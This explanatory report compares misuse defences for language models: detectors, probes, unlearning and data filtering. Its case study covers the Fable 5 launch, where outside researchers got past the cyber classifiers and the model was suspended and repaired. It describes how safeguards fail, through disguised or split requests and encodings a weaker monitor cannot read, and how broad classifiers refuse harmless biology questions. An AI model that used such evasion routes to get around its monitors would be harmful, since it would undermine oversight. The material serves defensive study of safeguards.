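These error rates partly reflect how Kramár and colleagues set the probes' thresholds. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. A different probe in the same study missed only 4 percent of the rewritten requests, but it flagged 44 percent of ordinary long inputs, which would make it useless in practice. This trade-off is especially hard in cybersecurity because harmful requests look so much like everyday programming. Anthropic's probe let through only about 1.4 percent of a stored collection of attacks, but those attacks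 concerned weapons, where fewer harmless requests resemble harmful ones, and the attackers had not been trying to beat that probe.

Independent researchers can't test the detectors that leading companies run on their own services, but they can test detectors on the open market. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared specialised detection products with general language models that the researchers simply asked to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. They used 990 plain prompts, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions.

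The simple question worked better than the products. GPT-4 recognised about 87 percent of harmful requests, whether plain or disguised, and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of harmless ones. LLM Guard, a specialised detector, caught about 80 percent of the disguised requests but almost none of the plain ones. It was evidently detecting the form of a jailbreak rather than harmful content. The researchers say in a forum post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, that some products would flag a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it came in a typical jailbreak template.

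The comparison was a little unfair to LLM Guard and another product, Prompt Guard, because their makers designed them to spot jailbreaks rather than harmful subjects. The general models' best scores also rest on few examples. All six caught every plain request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but there were only about 30 such requests, and a detector that misses nearly one in ten could catch all 30 by luck.

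Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answered requests that they labelled harmful when asked to classify them separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this up to 30 percent of the time, and Mistral Large did it more than half the time. A developer could therefore stop some misuse by having the model classify each request before answering it, although that roughly doubles the computation unless a smaller model does the classifying.

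The researchers concluded that detecting misuse depends mainly on general ability. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor study that tested 33 detectors from 17 developers, only partly supports this. On plain harmful content, the best specialised detectors now matched the best general models. Both caught 93 to 96 percent, and the specialised detectors were typically about five times faster. General models still did better on three of four sets of jailbreaks, but the leading commercial ones cost ten to a hundred times as much to run. Within a family of models, the more capable ones weren't better at catching misuse, though newer or larger ones raised fewer false alarms.

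These scores are for easy cases. Waibl and colleagues tested only content that was clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and even the best detectors missed at least 4 percent of the harmful content. The tests also left out attacks tailored to a particular model, so the results don't show how well any of the 33 detectors would perform against someone who had studied it for six hours.

### What no detector can do

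Better training could fix many of these failures, but two limits would remain even for a very good detector.

Detection can fail when every part of a harmful project looks harmless. Suppose that for each person who means harm, a thousand researchers ask the same question in the same words. A detector that sees only the question has to treat everyone alike, so it either blocks the researchers or lets the harmful user get an answer. If a project can be split into twenty such questions, no improvement in the detector's accuracy will reveal it. The exchange classifier catches some requests that arrive in pieces, because the model's answer combines the pieces. But if a person combines them outside the service, no single exchange contains anything harmful.

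A detector that checks an account's whole history does better, since few researchers would ask all twenty questions. But the history is incomplete if the attacker uses several accounts or several companies' models. Disabling a capability has a related weakness, since the model may be able to rebuild a lost procedure from the harmless knowledge it kept.

The other limit is the detector's computing power. If a request is scrambled so that reading it takes more computing than the detector has, but less than the guarded model has, the detector can't tell whether the request is harmful. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The paper also finds a similar barrier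 for filters that check answers.

The proof shows that such models and prompts exist, but not that anyone can easily construct the prompts for a model in use today. The GPQA results suggest that models of 2025 were still bad at working through heavily disguised prompts. A service could also refuse whatever its detector can't read, which would stop the attack but turn away some legitimate users. Still, the UK AI Security Institute describes a practical version of the problem, in which a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or an encoding that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

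Developers save money by making the detector much smaller than the model it guards, which widens the gap between the two that the proof depends on. Probes are a partial exception because they read the activations of the guarded model, which has to interpret a request before it can answer. The proof covers only filters outside the model, so it doesn't rule out a reliable probe. However, Google's probes did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

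## What each defence costs legitimate users

Broadening either defence usually makes it harder to beat, but also makes the service less useful to legitimate users. Disabling a capability can remove useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind, and a detector can block harmless requests. Researchers have measured both effects, but often with averages that don't show which users are affected.

### Damage that general tests miss

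Most unlearning appears to do little damage to performance on general tests. RMU lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by less than two points whichever subject it targeted. Tamper-resistant training does much more damage. When Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to biology, the model lost about 30 percent of its advantage over guessing, even excluding the subjects closest to the dangerous ones.

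In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data lost almost nothing on average across four general tests. Filtering avoids the damage that comes from altering a finished network, in which subjects are already mixed together. Adding a classifier as a second filtering stage generally reduced the harm to general knowledge, but left the models slightly better at dangerous biology.

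Averages like these are a poor measure of what a biologist loses. Three of the four tests measure how well a model reasons about everyday physical situations, completes short texts using common sense and predicts the last word of a passage. The fourth is MMLU, where virology makes up 166 of roughly 14,000 questions. A model that fell from 55 percent on virology to guessing would lose only about a third of a point on MMLU overall.

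Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for damage closer to the removed subject. They took keywords from the hazardous biology texts, had a language model use them to write harmless questions, and discarded every question that the texts could help answer. A language model graded answers to the remaining 105 questions from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 7.8 before unlearning and 4.5 after RMU, and 45.7 percent of the unlearned model's answers got the lowest grade, which usually meant gibberish or an unfinished answer. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.4 percent. Three other unlearning methods, applied to a different set of harmful texts, produced the lowest grade on 32 to 75 percent of such questions.

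Ko and colleagues also trained a model to search for harmless questions that the unlearned model would fail. One was how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry. They kept 75 questions for RMU, and the unlearned model's answers to 98.7 percent of them got the lowest grade, although the original model had answered them well. The search kept only questions that the unlearned model had already failed, so this figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary use.

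These gaps are hard to repair. Ko and colleagues took a model treated with one of the other methods and fine-tuned it on the questions it had failed. Its answers improved, but it also began giving harmful answers again, 10 percent of the time with one form of fine-tuning and 90 percent with another. They then added the failed questions to the material the model had to keep and repeated the unlearning. The harmful answers did not return, but each round created new gaps.

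RMU's design explains some of the damage. It scrambles the model's activations when text looks hazardous, and a harmless question can look hazardous because of the words around it. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, asked an RMU model which pigment makes plants green. The model answered chlorophyll, but when they added a preface about biosecurity, it produced nonsense.

A larger test of the same effect placed a WMDP question before each MMLU question and scored only the answer to the second. The RMU model's accuracy fell from 56.4 to 29.4 percent, not far above guessing. Inserting hazardous content into the MMLU question itself lowered accuracy less, to 51.5 percent. Someone who works on pathogens would often have such text in the conversation, so an ordinary MMLU score is a poor guide to how well the model would work for them.

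Ling and colleagues propose moving the activations for hazardous text towards those of similar harmless text instead of a random target. They store a collection of activations from harmless text. For a hazardous token with activations u, the method finds the nearest stored examples r₁, r₂ and so on, and minimises

Σ αⱼ × (1 − cos(u, rⱼ)),

where the weights αⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for closer examples. The later layers then receive activations of a kind they can process. In the test with a WMDP question placed first, this model's accuracy fell from 56.6 to 43.0 percent. It kept 57 percent of its advantage over guessing, compared with 14 percent for RMU. Some of the remaining loss may come from the distraction of an extra question, which could affect an untreated model too.

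### Refusals and silent errors

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, but it can make the model less useful to legitimate users than unlearning does. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) compared the two on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion weights. The table gives the results in percent. The middle column averages results on MMLU questions about biology, virology and subjects outside science. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the model had to write its own answers to virology questions.

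| Training | WMDP biology | Other knowledge | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 79.7 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 44.8 | 50.3 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Token inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 29.5 | 30.1 |

The model trained to refuse dangerous biology questions also refused nearly half of the harmless virology questions. The RMU model preserved more knowledge but never refused a virology question, so it gave its wrong answers without warning. Researchers may act on a confident wrong answer, whereas they would know to look elsewhere after a refusal.

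Lee and colleagues' own method, token inoculation, inserts a special marker before hazardous sentences during training, then trains the model to answer dangerous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. The service never inserts the marker for the public. This is suppression, and it works only on a hosted model, because anyone with the weights could supply the marker themselves.

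The method refuses more selectively, apparently because the model retains the dangerous knowledge. Lee and colleagues trained 24 versions, varying how many of the dangerous answers in the training data were correct. The versions that ended up with more knowledge of the dangerous subject were better at refusing only dangerous questions. The rank correlation was 0.54, which is moderate, and all the versions came from one model. If the result holds more widely, removing dangerous knowledge also removes part of what a model needs to recognise a harmless question. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that a model that has lost its knowledge of software vulnerabilities may fail to notice and avoid them in new situations.

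### Why hacking is harder to separate than virology

All of this damage comes from entanglement, the dependence of dangerous and useful abilities on the same weights. A simplified calculation shows why the degree of overlap matters so much. Let g be the direction in which changing the weights most affects a dangerous ability, and r the same for a useful one, both scaled to length 1. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them, so that c is 0 if the abilities are unrelated and 1 if they are the same. The smallest change that lowers the dangerous ability by one unit and leaves the useful one alone has length

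1 / √(1 − c²).

When c is 0.3, the length is 1.05, hardly more than if the abilities were unrelated. When c is 0.99, the length is 7.1, and a change that large will probably damage other knowledge stored in the model. When c is 1, the required change is impossible.

General biology and dangerous virology overlap less than one might expect. A model can learn photosynthesis, genetics and anatomy without reading about how to make a virus more transmissible, and only a small share of documents contain the specialised facts. Separating dangerous virology from the rest of virology is much harder. When Lee and colleagues mapped Qwen's activations, 43 percent of the harmless virology questions fell inside the region that held 90 percent of the dangerous ones. Chemistry has a similar problem, because a model may be able to work out dangerous reactions from basic principles. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't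 Do What You Think* (2024) points out that removing all high-school chemistry to prevent this would probably be too broad.

In cybersecurity, the overlap extends to ordinary programming. Finding a vulnerability and debugging both require following data through a program and noticing where the program does something its author didn't intend. Anthropic classes debugging and secure coding as benign and exploit development as high-risk, but a model that can no longer understand how a program fails will be worse at all three. Barez and colleagues add that a model might reconstruct security exploits by combining basic programming concepts, so removing only the texts about hacking may not remove the capability.

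Developers also have a commercial reason not to remove more capabilities. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the conflict between safety and usefulness with coding, which is highly valuable to customers but could also serve offensive cyber operations. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work for entire domains of science, but list its effect on offensive hacking as an open question because hacking is so closely intertwined with defence.

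When Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B, the model's general knowledge score fell by 7.5 points for the cybersecurity defence, less than the 12.6 points for biology. This seems to contradict the entanglement argument, but the damage expected from entanglement would be mostly to programming, which the test hardly measures. The score left out the subjects closest to cybersecurity, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions don't require a model to write or repair programs.

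### False alarms in ordinary traffic

Detectors avoid the problem of harmful and harmless capabilities being entangled in the weights, but they have to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. Sharma and colleagues ran their lighter classifiers on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more conversations. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported that their final system flagged 0.05 percent of queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system ran in the background, so its flags did not affect users.

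The improvement is smaller than those two figures suggest, because one is for conversations, the other is for queries, and the samples came from different periods. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with separate input and output classifiers, it refused 0.073 percent of production traffic. The final system refused about a third less than that, but slightly more than the two designs in between, which refused 0.038 and 0.036 percent. They also noticed that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists may have gained less than other users.

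Even at a rate of 0.05 percent, false alarms far outnumber real ones. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are truly dangerous. A detector that catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones and flags 0.05 percent of the rest raises:

- true alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alarms: 0.0005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 5,000

Only 95 of the 5,095 alarms, or about 1.9 percent, are real, so a service that acts on every alarm automatically will mostly be acting against harmless users. Catching all 100 dangerous exchanges would raise the share of real alarms only to 2 percent. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall more than fiftyfold, to about 0.001 percent. Checking every alarm by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 425 hours.

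The users affected by false alarms aren't a random sample of the public. Wybitul estimated that 0.85 percent of queries concern pathogens, which would be 85,000 of the 10 million exchanges. If all 5,000 false alarms fell among them, the false positive rate for people asking about pathogens would be about 6 percent, over a hundred times the overall rate.

### Fable 5 and the safety margin

Cunningham and colleagues set their detectors to flag very little. Anthropic made the opposite choice with Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate biologists, but it thought misuse could be catastrophic, and refining the classifiers first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It estimated that under 5 percent of sessions included a request that fell back to a weaker model.

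Many of these blocks were deliberate. Anthropic blocks some requests that are very likely harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it calls these requests the "safety margin". It says that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to pass its cybersecurity classifiers, and that the margin was larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Lowering a classifier's blocking threshold to catch more misuse can sharply increase the number of harmless requests it blocks. Suppose a classifier scores each request. Harmless requests near a dangerous subject average 0 and dangerous ones average 3, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the service blocks everything above 1.5, it misses 6.7 percent of the dangerous requests and blocks 6.7 percent of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 cuts the misses to 1.1 percent but blocks 24 percent of the harmless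 requests. The classifier separates the two groups as well as before, but the developer has chosen to accept more refusals in order to miss fewer attacks.

Published false positive rates can also leave out much of the burden on professionals. When Fable 5's classifiers block a legitimate penetration tester who asks for an exploit, they have worked as intended, so the block doesn't count as a false positive.

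Outside testers found that Fable 5's blocks were heavily concentrated in a few subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, collects several of their results from before the biology update. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Counting every refusal as a failure lowered Fable 5's overall score on the Vals index only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 93.18 to 55.56 percent.

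The higher GPQA score includes answers from Opus 4.8, so fallback made up for nearly all of the loss on exam questions. It may help less with harder work. Evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. The pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6 percent on those diverted to Opus 4.8, although the diverted tasks may have been harder. Users lose the most when only the stronger model can solve their problem.

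Another outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, names no author but describes a method that others could repeat. It put 120 harmless MMLU questions to Fable 5 and to Opus 4.8 as a control. Opus answered them all, while Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43:

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
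| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. With only 15 questions per subject, chance could explain why high-school biology was blocked more often than virology, but the classifiers were clearly blocking elementary biology. The computer security result differs from the near-total refusals that Vals AI saw, probably because these questions tested knowledge, while the cybersecurity classifiers detect requests to do something. The test ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a block appeared as an error. One such error can stop the whole job when several agents work together.

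Some users had trouble without asking about biology. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. He wrote that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session on his account, including one where he had typed only a greeting. One bug report isn't enough to tell how common this was.

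The August 2026 update to the biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 could now help users with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. But virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. On its help page, Anthropic also lists drug design as blocked and advises against using Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 for professional biology research.

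Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards produce 60 percent fewer false positives, which helps cybersecurity users. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't show how much better the classifiers have become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

### Comparing the two costs

The measurements allow a rough comparison on the same 10 million exchanges. A narrow detector with a 0.05 percent false positive rate would wrongly flag about 5,000. RMU would spoil about 39,000 answers if it affected the 85,000 exchanges about pathogens at the same 45.7 percent rate as Ko and colleagues' questions. A detector as broad as Fable 5's at launch would divert nearly all 85,000, along with many other questions about biology. An 85 percent cut would reduce the 85,000 to about 13,000, but it probably wouldn't apply to pathogen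 questions, since virology is still blocked.

These figures combine different models and tests, and a better unlearning method than RMU would do less damage. Still, they suggest that detection harms legitimate users less than unlearning only if the developer keeps it narrow. A broad detector can affect more people than unlearning does, although with fallback they get a competent answer from a weaker model instead of gibberish. Filtering might do less harm than RMU, but the published general scores don't show whether it does, because the tests barely cover subjects closely related to the ones removed.

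Both defences hinder vaccine researchers. Unlearning removes knowledge they need, and the August update left their subject blocked. Until they get into Anthropic's access programme, they have to use an Opus model. It is weaker than Fable 5, but nobody has deliberately removed its knowledge of virology.

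## Whether a defence can be repaired after release

People have beaten nearly every defence in the preceding sections, so what a developer can do afterwards matters. The best-documented public case is the launch of Claude Fable 5, which relied heavily on classifiers to prevent its misuse in cyberattacks. In about three weeks, an outside company found a way past the classifiers, the US government forced the model offline, and Anthropic retrained a classifier and brought the model back.

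### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. That week, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, got the model to provide information that the classifiers should have blocked. Amazon notified Anthropic promptly, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

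Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with the administration that the bypass was narrow. The administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, Digital Today reports. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an order under US export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that sent Fable a greeting every minute. The last reply came at 9:58 p.m., so the worldwide withdrawal came less than five hours after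 the order.

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) gives conflicting accounts of what happened before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes' notice and no earlier warning of a security threat. Officials may also have had other reasons to act. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company. The order is therefore weak evidence of how serious the bypass was.

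On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### What the bypass exposed

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had worked only on requests within its safety margin, which it blocks even though they are probably harmless.

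Katie Moussouris, who founded a company that helps others handle vulnerability reports, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and agreed. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the behaviour as everyday defensive work. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In a letter described in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, nearly 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the controls, noting that other models can reproduce the findings. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so the letter mainly reflects what its signatories knew about such models in general.

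The exploit demonstration fits Anthropic's account less well than the rest does. Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, and the demonstration seems to be an example of that, even if a much weaker model could have written the exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the withdrawal, mentioned only minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

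Critics read the episode as a failure of detection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, considers the restriction on cyberattacks to have failed within days. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people can easily bypass those safeguards, Fable 5 could carry the same risk. That would require a bypass that reaches the model's most advanced hacking skills, and nobody has published evidence of one. A hacker claimed a separate jailbreak soon after launch, but Anthropic denied that it was real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. On the public evidence, the classifiers failed on borderline requests within two days, but it is unknown how they would have performed against a determined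 attempt to reach the most advanced skills.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", which would include the version the government had just forced offline. But this is Anthropic's summary of their view, and the Center for AI Safety says officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he gave no results.

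### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained an improved classifier that, by its own measurements, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says that in the other cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* calls the fix a single filter tuned to one technique, and the 99 percent figure applies only to that technique. Anthropic gave no figure for how often the classifier stops variations it didn't see in training, which would be a better measure of the repair.

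When Anthropic announced the fix, it admitted that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted this in June, when she wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. The 99 percent figure is consistent with her prediction, because a classifier can block useful work along with the behaviour it targets. She adds in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos.

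For these users, the repair had much the same effect as disabling the capability, because their flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. But a developer can reverse a change to a classifier, and Anthropic later loosened the rules on vulnerability searches for Fable 5.1.

Eighteen days passed between the order and its removal, including the negotiations, so the retraining itself probably took less time. Neither the withdrawal nor the new classifier could undo what people had obtained from the model during its first three days. The stored conversations at least made it possible to search for earlier uses of the technique. But a company that deletes conversations after 30 days, as Anthropic normally does, will have lost most of the evidence if it learns of a jailbreak after two months.

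### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government disagreed in June about how bad the bypass was, and they had no common measure to settle it. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, while working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared standard. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
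|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker, widely available models do as well | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
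| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it because a single output is severe enough to require a response, because the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others, or because nobody can fix it soon.

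Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell then would have been serious if no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

That bypass would also be rated CJS-0, going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report. The scale alone wouldn't have ended the dispute over capability gain, because officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. But it would have narrowed the dispute to a testable question, since anyone with the report could have given the same tasks to other models.

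Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools makes jailbreaks of hosted models count as less severe whenever somebody publishes a stronger open-weight model, even though those jailbreaks help attackers as much as before. Two developers with equally capable models could also each excuse a jailbreak by pointing to the other's model. This measure is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because fixing one that adds nothing to what attackers already have won't stop them. But it is a poor guide to how much danger the models pose together.

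### Patching and recall

Anthropic could withdraw and repair Fable 5 because it held the weights. A developer that had disabled the capability in a hosted model could also withdraw the model, and could put a classifier in front of it within weeks. The ability to repair a defence after release therefore comes from hosting the model. Detection always has this advantage because it can be enforced only on a hosted model.

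The defences differ in how long a repair takes. A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the model it guards. If unlearning fails, the developer has to change the model's weights again and recheck its other abilities. Re-applying a saved unlearning change is quick, but it only restores protection that a customer's fine-tuning has weakened and doesn't fix a flaw in the unlearning itself. If a data filter missed a whole subject, the thorough repair is to pretrain the model again.

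None of these repairs can fix weights that other people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a better version, but an attacker will keep the old one. Disabling a capability therefore has to withstand attacks that nobody has thought of when the model is released. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* were already public when Rosati and colleagues showed in October 2026 that rewriting the weights could make one of them learn faster. However important that result is, O'Brien and colleagues can't update the copies that people already have.

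In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic gives this as one reason they may carry more risk than hosted models, along with the difficulty of adding guardrails and monitoring use. Anthropic still opposes a ban. It calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argues that barring US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. It wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. It concedes that the tests would have to be global to work, and would need China's government to take part.

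Anthropic competes with the developers of open-weight models, so it has an interest in how people see the risks of those models. Its point about recall doesn't depend on that interest, and Casper and colleagues make the same point. Its disagreement with an industry letter, which said broad access helps defenders more than attackers, is more open to dispute. Anthropic expects the opposite in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence against it would take years. If Anthropic is right, a failed attempt to disable a capability in a published model would be worst in biology, which is also where the evidence for filtering is strongest.

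Central control also carries a risk, because if a developer can withdraw a model, a government can order it to do so. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, who said that British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5 when it was switched off. Politicians in several European countries called for AI systems that a foreign government could not switch off. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't face this risk, and it has little use for knowledge of how to build weapons. For such users, a published model with that knowledge filtered out may be better than a hosted model with a good detector.

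Sometimes the developer has to restore a capability. Anthropic could return Mythos 5 to selected organisations on June 26, four days before it could offer Fable 5 to everyone, because the two models use the same weights with different safeguards. A developer that had filtered the training data would need a second model to do the same, unless it had built in removable modules.

### What a developer can show before release

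Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours. None found a universal jailbreak. Amazon then found a narrow bypass within two days of the release. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which covered only universal jailbreaks. But a buyer or official who heard only "no universal jailbreaks" could easily have expected stronger protection.

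Even for universal jailbreaks, a clean record proves less than it seems to. Part of the testing was a public bounty programme with over 1,000 hours of attempts, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in H hours is

e^(−rH).

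If testers find successful attacks at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that they find none in H hours falls to 5 percent when rH is about 3. A thousand hours without a success therefore make a rate above one per 333 hours unlikely, but the rate could still be just below that. At that rate, 10,000 people of the same skill, each spending an hour on the model after launch, would find about 30 successful attacks. Most members of the public are less skilled than paid testers, which lowers the number. But an exceptional attacker's rate may be far higher than the average, and one universal jailbreak is enough to let others misuse the model if its finder shares it. A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a long run of failures, because it establishes that the weakness exists.

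Tests of disabling have the same limitation. If a safeguard survives 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the developer learns only that this attack failed with these data and settings. But the developer can also offer other evidence. If it filtered the training data, it can document what went into the data and how much the filter missed on a labelled sample. If it used unlearning, it can fine-tune the model on unrelated text to check whether the capability was only suppressed. These checks need computing time more than expert labour, so a developer can run many of them. As Rosati and colleagues showed, though, they can't prove that relearning will be slow.

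Outsiders can test published weights more easily than they can test a company's detector. Anyone can download the weights and attack them for as long as they like, and others can repeat the result on the same model. That is how Łucki and colleagues exposed the weakness of RMU. A detector runs on the company's computers, so the company can close a tester's account, and test results may no longer apply after the company retrains the detector. After the June suspension, the public had to rely on Anthropic's summary of CAISI's tests and on one outside expert's reading of a report that Amazon had not published. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bracy that AI needs independent testing and that companies' blog posts about their own tests are not enough.

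Anthropic has since promised designated government partners earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. With open-weight models, outsiders usually get to examine the weights only after publication, when the developer can no longer fix them. Developers could avoid this by giving independent testers the weights for a few months before publication and letting them fine-tune and rewrite the weights as an attacker would.

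## Which defence holds up better as models grow and computing gets cheaper

Tests before publication measure how well a model's safeguards resist current attacks. Published weights stay available for years, while the computing needed to attack them gets cheaper. Almost all the tests of removal also used models far smaller than the ones companies sell, so it matters whether removal gets stronger or weaker as models grow.

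### Filtering at seven sizes

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They increased the training data with model size, from about 1 billion tokens of general text to 99 billion, and always added 1 percent of text on four sensitive subjects. At each size, they compared an ordinary model with one trained on filtered data and with a GRAM model, which has a removable module for each sensitive subject. The filtered and GRAM models kept virology but lost cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code.

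To compare models of different sizes, they used the score from their other experiments, which they call the compute ratio. They recorded the ordinary model's error in predicting text on each subject about 100 times during training and fitted a curve:

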